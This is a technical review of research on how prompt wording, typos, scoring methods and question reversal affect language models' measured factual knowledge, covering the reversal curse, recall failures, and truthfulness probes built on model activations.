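The model gets half marks for a correct answer. If another template leads it to write "50 years", its score doubles, although its answer means the same thing.

The other method compares the probabilities of the answer options and ignores what the model would write. One template requires a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that would answer B in this form might give "I" a probability of 0.98 as the next token, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003. Its full reply would be right, but a program that compares only the letters would record A. Templates that number the options instead of lettering them can cause similar problems.

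### How stable answers are across templates

The clearest case is Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. When scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When scored by the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also state that accuracy varied by 0.17 under the judge, but a range that wide would require a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, so they may have meant 0.017.

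The maximum possible for that range is about 0.33, so a value of 0.28 means the accuracies must have clustered near the two ends. Some templates gave nearly full marks, while others gave about 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options. This looks like a scoring method that works on some templates and fails completely on others, rather than a model whose knowledge fades gradually.

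The models' ranking also became more stable across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates give the same ranking and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with scoring by option probabilities to 0.92 with scoring by the judge.

The improvement was smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's main result for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes the three commercial models. If those are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest, their ranks are likely to stay the same across prompts, which raises the correlation.

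Rule-based scoring can work as well as a model judge. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the automatic scoring uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. The benefit therefore comes from recognising correct answers in different forms, which doesn't require a model judge. Using a judge also reduced the variation in two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, so the stability is not just a recent improvement in models. But Hua and colleagues did not rescore the early experiments, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point gap came from scoring.

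They also checked the judge against people. Three students marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates barely affect correctness. But for the other 27%, some answers were right and others wrong, and automatic scoring can't explain that because people marked them. On GPQA, answers were mixed for 48% of questions. Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of these difficult questions, and small changes to a prompt can easily change a guess.

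Average accuracy can hide such changes. If changing the template turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and a different 10% from wrong to right, the average stays the same. A low standard deviation in accuracy across templates makes it easier to compare models, but a user who asks one question may still get a different answer after a small change to the prompt.

A model judge can add its own sensitivity to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two model judges chose the better of two replies to each of ten questions, under two versions of the judging instructions. One judge chose the same reply under both versions for eight questions, and the other did so for seven. Checking a reply against a known answer should be easier than choosing between two replies, and the judge that Hua and colleagues used agreed closely with people on every benchmark except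 NarrativeQA, where agreement was moderate.

### Different scores for models trained on the same text

It is hard to prove that a score understates a model's knowledge, because nobody knows exactly what a commercial model has learned. To get around this, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained their own models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both sets should have had access to the same facts.

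On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Common corrections for answer length widened this gap. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The Spanish model seems to have known about as much as the English one, but the benchmark's wording of the answers suited it less well.

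Rewording only the correct answers, and keeping the version with the highest probability, raised the English models' accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. This gain is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the extra wordings would raise accuracy even if a model knew nothing. Suppose a model scores every wording at random. If the right answer gets six wordings and each of three wrong answers gets one, the right answer has the highest score six times out of nine, or 67% of the time, instead of 25% with one wording each.

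To avoid this, Janeiro and colleagues recommend rewording every option and comparing the best version of each. This method reduced the differences between models trained on the same text to less than one percentage point. They saw similar effects of wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

Scoring a model on its best wording counts a fact as known if the model recognises it in any form. Haller and colleagues ask whether the model recognises it in every form. A model that accepts one wording of a fact and rejects five others would do well on the first standard and badly on the second. So although using the best wording is a fairer way to compare models, it doesn't settle whether their knowledge is brittle.

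### Editing the question itself

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. It reports that meaning-preserving changes lower average performance by up to about 21% and account for up to half of a model's performance variance. Mark Ibrahim and Samuel Bell worked on both this paper and the study by Haller and colleagues.

They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, three Llama models and three Qwen 3 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some edits to the prompts damage words with typos, splits, merges or extra spaces. Others surround the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or new lines, add a persona or emotional phrase, or paraphrase the question. For prompts without worked examples, the table gives each model's average accuracy and its change in percentage points.

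| Model | Unedited accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks around the prompt | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

The typos hurt every model, but they were heavy, with the default setting targeting about half the words in a question. Adding five quotation marks to each end of a question barely affected the commercial models, and apart from GPT-5, the models handled paraphrases well. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

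The largest drop in the table may be mostly a scoring problem. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9%, about as well as guessing. When the prompt also contained worked examples, it scored 10.7%, far below what a model with no relevant knowledge should get by picking options at random. The scoring program accepts only a letter inside a special answer tag, so the model probably often failed to produce a readable tag, which is the kind of failure Hua and colleagues warn about.

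Results on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, also show that an edit can ruin an answer without affecting knowledge. Word-level edits cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied the damaged words into their programs, and a program won't run if a variable name contains a space.

But formatting does not explain all of the variation. In a separate test of reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where they could not extract an answer. Typos, extra spaces and the deletion of common words still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 percentage points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the loss was 2.38 points. Reasoning improved accuracy overall but removed only a small part of the sensitivity.

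Romanou and colleagues also checked whether the edits kept the meaning, which Haller and colleagues don't report doing. A model judge compared 2,400 original questions with their edited versions and found that only five edits had removed or changed crucial information. Human experts agreed with the judge on 94% of a smaller sample. This is useful evidence, but the judges saw each original beside its edited version, which can make a misspelled word much easier to recognise than it would be alone.

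### What half the variance means

To separate difficult questions from sensitive ones, Romanou and colleagues give each answer a mark of 1 or 0 and divide the variance of the marks into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

Variance between questions arises because some questions are consistently easier than others. Variance within a question arises when the model gets some versions of it right and others wrong. Suppose a model answers five versions of each of four questions. It gets two questions right every time, one wrong every time and one right in three of the five versions. Its accuracy is 0.65, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Only the question with mixed results has variance within it, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 0.06 when averaged over the four questions. Prompt sensitivity accounts for 0.06/0.2275, or about 26%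 of the total variance.

The share of variance due to prompt edits can be high even when answers hardly change. If a model gets nine questions right in all five versions of the prompt and a tenth right in four, only one of its 50 answers is wrong. The total variance is 0.0196 and the part within questions is 0.016, so prompt sensitivity accounts for 82%. The finding that edits explain up to half of the variance therefore doesn't mean they change half of the answers.

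The share also depends on how harsh the edits are. Each version ran only once, so the share includes any randomness in the model's output, and Romanou and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hua and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues reached conclusions that conflict more than their results do. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and layout but left the benchmark questions as published. In the stronger models that Romanou and colleagues tested, most of the damage came from changing the words of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 was also fairly stable under the edits most similar to a new template, such as surrounding the prompt with extra characters.

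The choice of statistic adds to the contrast. Hua and colleagues emphasise the standard deviation, while Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop within each group of edits. If a model scores 0.80 under eleven prompts and 0.74 under a twelfth, the standard deviation is only about 0.017, but the worst prompt lowers the score by six percentage points.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on naturally reworded questions, let them answer in their own words, and used scoring designed to treat all versions of a question alike. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing.

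Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual results were less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the original wording gave a different result from the most common one across all wordings. Up to 47% of paraphrase groups contained conflicting results. GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA was half a percentage point higher when scored by the most common result than by the original wording, but the two results differed on 16% of questions.

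Some of these differences are between a wrong answer and no answer, not between right and wrong. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a model that switches between the last two also counts as inconsistent. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5's result with the original wording differed from its majority-vote result on 21.8% of questions. It was correct on only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so at most 15.9% of questions can have changed to or from correct. At least 5.9% must have changed between incorrect and not attempted.

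A model can be consistent on this same benchmark because it is consistently wrong. GPT-4.1-mini answered only 15.7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in this study, yet in the human check by Hua and colleagues, its agreement across templates was highest on SimpleQA, at 88%. Most of that agreement probably came from questions it got wrong every time.

### Robustness depends on the task

Some benchmarks are more sensitive to prompts than others. Across 24 reasonable prompts, scores on MMLU typically varied by 4 to 5%, and by as much as 10.98%. On *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor, they typically varied by about 2%, and by at most 3.74%.

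How consistently models answer across prompts also depends on the kind of question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models on factual questions and on surveys of values and political opinions. It measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that gave a model's most common answer, which averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. Consistency stayed above 0.91 with paraphrases and spelling mistakes, but fell to 0.407 when the order of the options changed.

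The consistency score for option order is suspiciously low, at 0.485 on factual questions alone. A model's consistency on a question cannot be lower than its share of correct answers, so this score would mean the models chose the right option less than half the time after shuffling. The scoring may have compared letters instead of the options' contents. If so, a model that correctly changed its letter when the right answer moved from A to C would have been marked inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues describe converting replacement labels back to the original options, but do not clearly describe doing this for shuffled options.

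More recent models still have trouble with typos. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. In 10% of the words, they replaced one character with one from a neighbouring key. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Reasoning slightly reduced the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 but seems to have increased it for GPT-5.4, though 400 questions are too few to be sure of the difference between the two settings.

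In four smaller open models, adding words such as "um" had almost no effect, so prompt length is not the main problem. Zhu and colleagues trace much of the damage to typos that break familiar words into unusual tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, character errors like those text scanners make split words into even more pieces but barely reduced accuracy, apparently because the pieces were familiar.

The mathematics results also include edits that changed a problem's meaning, because swapping neighbouring characters could alter a number. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", a model may solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Of the problems they had solved before the edit, the smaller models got 77% wrong when the swap changed a number and 33% wrong otherwise. The 33% is better evidence of brittleness, because the numbers in those problems were intact.

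### What scoring cannot explain

The scoring argument applies to the part of Haller and colleagues' evidence that uses P(True), which compares the probabilities of two option letters. Hua and colleagues distrust this kind of method. A misspelt statement might make the model more likely to comment on the spelling than to give a letter. P(True) would then depend on the small probabilities left for A and B, which may have little to do with truth.

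Still, the objection is weaker for Haller and colleagues' study than for benchmarks with changing templates, because the study used the same P(True) prompt for every edit. The prompt's six worked examples and final opening bracket also make a letter the natural next token. A constant preference for A wouldn't lower the AUC, because it wouldn't change the order of the scores. Scoring could lower the AUC only if its errors varied from statement to statement. Adding p(A) and p(B) for each edited statement is one way to test for this. A sum close to 1 would mean that the model put little probability on other replies.

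This argument cannot explain why the activation probes perform worse, because a probe involves no answer options and no written reply. Typos could cause this decline by breaking up familiar tokens, but they cannot explain the drop for inverted sentences with correctly spelled words. Those sentences may instead make it harder for the model to retrieve a fact that it has stored well.

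## The view that facts are stored but hard to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that language models often fail to recall facts they have stored, much as a person who can't name an actor may still recognise the name in a list or remember it a minute later. By their measure, the strongest models they tested have stored nearly all the facts in a large test set, and most of these models' errors come from failing to recall them. If so, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the fact.

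### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Outside researchers can't inspect the parameters of most commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues define storage and recall by behaviour. One of their examples is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The source text mentions Oasis first, so Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

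The model answers each question q eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade g(q) is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out partial and unclear answers. For a fact f, the two definitions are

the model encodes f if ∃ q ∈ E(f) such that g(q) > 0.5

the model knows f if ∀ q ∈ Q(f), g(q) > 0.5

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". E(f) contains two tasks that recreate the conditions of training. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to just before "Boardwalk" and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence. Q(f) contains four questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language.

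Thinking is the intermediate text that a model may write before its final answer. A model could use it to deduce a fact it hasn't stored, so Calderon and colleagues test encoding without thinking. They test knowledge both with and without it. These tests give five possible profiles, shown here with invented results for the Oasis fact. Each number is how many of eight answers are correct.

| Profile | Better of the two encoding tasks | Worst of the four questions | Worst of the four, with thinking |
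|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recall failure | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Direct recall | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Recall with thinking | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Inference without encoding | 2 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row, the model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

### How much the models encode and recall

The test set has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Each fact has ten questions: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses, and its grades matched GPT-5's on 98.2% of a sample.

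The table gives each profile's share of the facts for six of the models. The rest, at most about 1%, is inference without encoding.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall only with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
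| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, encode 95 to 98% of the facts. They fail to recall 26 to 34% without thinking (the paper's introduction gives 25 to 33%) and 11 to 12% with thinking.

Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers usually thought models got rare facts wrong because they hadn't stored them.

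Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the smallest model had encoded few facts that it could then fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose with size, from 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and then 47% in the largest.

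The best models store nearly all of the facts, but the much smaller ones in which Haller and colleagues found brittle knowledge don't. Gemma 3 4B, which appears in both studies, encoded less than half of the Wikipedia facts. The True-False statements are mostly simpler, so the model may well have stored a larger share of those.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task and each question, independently. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though it is no worse at answering bare questions than at completing passages. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, which makes this effect smaller. Still, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the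 facts it had encoded, and all four questions for only about 65%.

### Rewording a question and reversing it

The four questions differ in wording and direction, but only the change in wording is a surface perturbation. Rewording "Where did Oasis play their first show?" doesn't change the correct answer, while reversing the question changes it from the Boardwalk to Oasis. A model that can answer in only one direction has a gap in its knowledge, but this isn't brittleness because the model hasn't given different answers to the same question.

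Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between the two phrasings in any of 104 tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of questions.

This is good evidence that models cope with ordinary changes of phrasing, but it doesn't cover typos, translations or inverted sentences. One pair of questions asks for the bassist who formed the band Love and Money "along with three former members of Friends Again" or "with the three guys from Friends Again", both in clear English with all the names intact. Correcting for 104 tests also makes small differences harder to detect. If the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, they could have missed a gap of less than about five percentage points. Faghih and colleagues also compared answers question by question and found that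 equal success rates can hide changes in opposite directions.

GPT-5 knew 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was asked in the direct direction and 74% when it was reversed, and all the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. Together with GPT-5's overall rate of direct recall, these figures imply that, of the encoded facts it failed to recall directly, it missed about half only in reverse, about a quarter only in the direct direction, and the rest in both. Reversal therefore accounts for much of the recall problem that Calderon and colleagues report, and Haller and colleagues didn't make this kind of change to their statements.

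### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son.

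GPT-4's training data may have mentioned most of these families in one order. To control the order, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They gave the model 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. For facts learned with the description first, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time and the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts learned with the name first, the figures were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other.

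The way models learn helps to explain this. To learn a sentence that begins with a name, a model raises the probability of the description given the name:

P(description | name)

Answering a reverse question depends on P(name | description), which the model never had to predict in training. This probability is logically related to P(description | name), but a training step that improves one need not improve the other.

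Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models had learned a reverse link too weak to produce a correct answer. For facts learned name-first, they gave the model the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one, but found no detectable difference. When the original sentence was in the prompt, models could reverse it, so they could do the logic but hadn't stored the fact in a form that let them apply it.

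### What success on multiple choice shows

Calderon and colleagues think that models store the information in both directions. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that "the reversal curse is a recall problem." When Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of their 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They argue that a model with no reverse association should fail whatever the format.

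A model can also answer a reverse multiple-choice question by working forward from the options. Suppose the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the options are Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede. The model can start with "Oasis", recall where that band first played, and match the place to the one in the question. This uses only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, so a correct answer doesn't require a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

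Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this explanation in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on text about invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Guessing would give about 25% on multiple choice. The open-question scores measure how many words of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

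| Order in training | Model has to supply | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

In the second row, the model failed on open questions but succeeded on multiple choice, which resembles what Calderon and colleagues found. In the last row, by contrast, it could usually supply the name when asked an open question, but did little better than guessing when the name was one of four options.

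The last row makes sense if the model starts from a name and looks up the description, because that model had learned only to go from descriptions to names. The idea that recognition is just an easier form of recall can't explain this result. When Lin and colleagues asked four models to write down the relevant fact before answering, the models began with a name in about 70 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

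Lin and colleagues take the success on multiple choice as evidence that models grasp the equivalence and mainly have trouble with backward recall. But their results fit a weaker conclusion at least as well, which is that the model has stored the fact in one direction and the options let it use that direction. For example, GPT-5 may have stored where Oasis first played without any usable link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis.

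Models that learn to answer reverse questions may do so by storing a second copy of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, sometimes including the name that came first in a sentence. On a set of invented celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86.4% accuracy on reverse questions, and Gemma 3 4B, trained with a related method, reached 45.0%. Accuracy was near zero with ordinary training, and 0% when the researchers hid other words but never the name that came first.

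Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at activations in models that had learned to reverse facts, and found that the activation for a fact remained far from the one for its reverse. In the models trained with the related method, a linear probe given the difference between two activations couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. These results are consistent with the models storing the two directions separately, although a non-linear link could still exist. If they are stored separately, some of the failures that Calderon and colleagues count as recall failures are cases where the model never stored the fact in the direction asked.

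### Knowledge that a probe finds and the answers don't show

Research on hidden knowledge, which compares what a model writes with what a probe can read from its activations, also supports the recall view. In 2024, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reported an early test with Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and let a probe choose one. The probe helped little on questions the model usually got right, but when wrong answers were at least as common as right ones, it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases.

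Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the idea more precise. For each question, they compare every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K is similar to an AUC computed within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if, averaged over many facts, K is clearly higher for a score based on the model's activations than for any score based on its outputs.

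One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The table leaves out two of the wrong answers, "Stellantis" and "BMW engines".

| Score based on | Volvo Buses (right) | Volvo (right) | BMW (wrong) | BMW Group (wrong) | K |
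|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3/8 |
| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8/8 |

The model would write "BMW" about three times in four, yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Its highest score is only 0.465, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would classify every answer as wrong. The activations contain enough information to rank the correct answers first, but the probe does not identify Volvo Buses as correct with confidence.

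Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. When the samples didn't include the reference answer, the researchers added it by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 samples. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked it near the bottom.

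This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing among the 1,000 samples with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers also added correct answers that were missing from the samples, but this requires already knowing the answers.

The probe had an advantage over the output-based scores because it was trained on labelled examples. The experiment also provides little evidence about brittleness. K for a fact is defined as an average over all phrasings of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only one to save computing time. A fact hidden from the output under that phrasing could appear under another.

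Calderon and colleagues suggest that a fact that seems accessible only through a model's activations may be one the model can recall in the right context. For example, Gemma might produce "Volvo Buses" when given the opening of an article about the Volvo B58, even though it didn't when given only the question. Researchers could test this explanation by running a probe and the encoding tasks on the same facts. If the probe often found facts that the model couldn't produce even from the original passage, the explanation would be incomplete. If it rarely did, hidden knowledge and recall failure would be largely the same thing.

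### How thinking recovers facts

The strongest evidence for the recall view is that thinking helps models recover facts they have encoded. In the models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only about 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It also helped most where recall was weakest, narrowing GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

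Thinking helps models answer questions like where Oasis first played, but it isn't obvious why, since these questions need no calculation. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking only makes answers more varied, so that models give the correct one by chance more often. In the models trained to think, however, correct answers also became more consistent. Consistency fell for Gemma 3, which they only asked to reason step by step, so chance may explain much of its gain.

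They also considered whether the models deduced the answers from other facts. They think this is unlikely, because the questions are simple and thinking helped much more with encoded facts than with other facts. That comparison isn't decisive, because encoded facts are probably better documented on average, so models may also know more related facts that they could use to deduce the answer.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy was 26.2% on one set of factual questions, up from 20.6% with no thinking, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The model seems to use the extra tokens for further computation, even when they are meaningless. But on the first set of questions, the benefit grew up to about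 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Real thinking worked better than filler, and this seems to be mainly because the model recalls related facts as it thinks. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit, measured by how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. Thinking can also mislead the model, because it may invent the related facts. Final answers were much more likely to be wrong when it did.

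Models may not yet use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models recall facts less well than they can, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve their recall.

### Where recall failure and brittle knowledge differ

A model can pass the encoding test by continuing text that it has memorised. The prompt gives it a passage from Wikipedia, often around 100 words long, and the model needs to succeed on only one of two tasks. Calderon and colleagues themselves describe encoding as a form of memorisation. But a model that has memorised a passage about Oasis hasn't necessarily learned a general fact about Oasis.

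If a model can complete that passage but can't answer the bare question, Calderon and colleagues would say that it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, while Haller and colleagues would say that its knowledge is brittle. These are largely two names for the same result. Calderon and colleagues even suggest that models store facts "in ways that remain tied to their acquisition", which is close to the brittle-knowledge view. Both groups expect robust knowledge to survive a change of wording. They disagree about whether the model holds a general fact that it often fails to recall, or only something tied to certain passages and phrasings.

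If a model has stored only familiar phrasings, it should need a prompt that resembles them to recall a fact. If it has stored the fact in a more general form, related facts or extra computation should also help. The experiments on thinking favour the second possibility for many facts, because even meaningless filler helped. They don't rule out the first, because a model that lists related facts may be recreating part of the passage it learned from.

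Typos seem to cause a different problem. If they mainly made facts harder to recall, thinking should reduce the damage, as it did for reverse questions. But in the tests by Romanou and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, thinking helped little or even seemed to increase the damage. Those benchmarks included problems that need more than recall, so a cleaner test would add typos to simple factual questions and compare the results with and without thinking.

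Haller and colleagues found that typos and inverted word order made it harder for probes to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. This is also hard to explain as a simple recall failure. A statement such as "Berlin is a city in France" already names both the city and the country, so the model only has to judge the claim, not produce a missing name. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise a correct answer that they couldn't recall. The recall view can therefore account for the probe results only if unusual wording also interferes with the lookup needed to judge a complete statement.

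That could well happen, and it can be tested, though neither study includes such a test. Researchers could keep the statement misspelt, add either related facts before it that don't give away the answer or filler text after it, and then refit the probe. AUC should recover at least partly if the model stored the fact in a general form, but change little if it stored only familiar phrasings.

The two groups also disagree about whether probes are the right tool. Calderon and colleagues relied on behaviour partly because they consider it an open question whether measures based on internal states show what a model has encoded, and they cite six papers on this point, including Haller and colleagues'. Haller and colleagues instead treat the poor performance of a refitted probe as evidence about the model's knowledge. This is justified only if the probe would have detected any difference between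 true and false that the activations still contained.

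## The view that the probe fails, not the representation

A truthfulness probe can do badly on reworded statements even when the model's activations still separate true from false. The probe may rely on a feature that matches truth only in its training sentences, or it may read a token whose activations a nearby typo has changed. Problems like these explain several well-known probe failures. But most of those failures involved probes trained on one kind of statement and tested on another, while Haller and colleagues refitted theirs for every edit. Whether the objection applies to their result depends on how much of the separation between true and false a refitted probe can miss.

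### Why probes get negated statements backwards

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes of Azaria and Mitchell on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They trained the probes on statements without negation and tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes did worse than chance. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data didn't fix the probes' poor performance on negated scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned another feature that correlates with truth in statements without negation.

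A result far below chance is more informative than one at chance. A probe with an AUC of 0 scores every false statement above every true one, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 1. In that case the activations still separate true from false, but in the opposite direction from the plain statements.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the reversal with two directions in activation space. In simplified form,

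activation ≈ average + t·g + t·p·s

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction that flips when the sentence contains "not". Subtracting the false activations from the true ones gives 2(g + s) for plain statements and 2(g − s) for negated ones. A probe trained on plain statements therefore points along g + s. If g and s are at right angles, the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

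(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

When g is longer than s, the probe works on negated statements too. When they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and when s is longer, the probe labels true ones false and false ones true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found all of these cases in one model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). They trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probe was nearly perfect on plain sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, but it did well by the middle layers.

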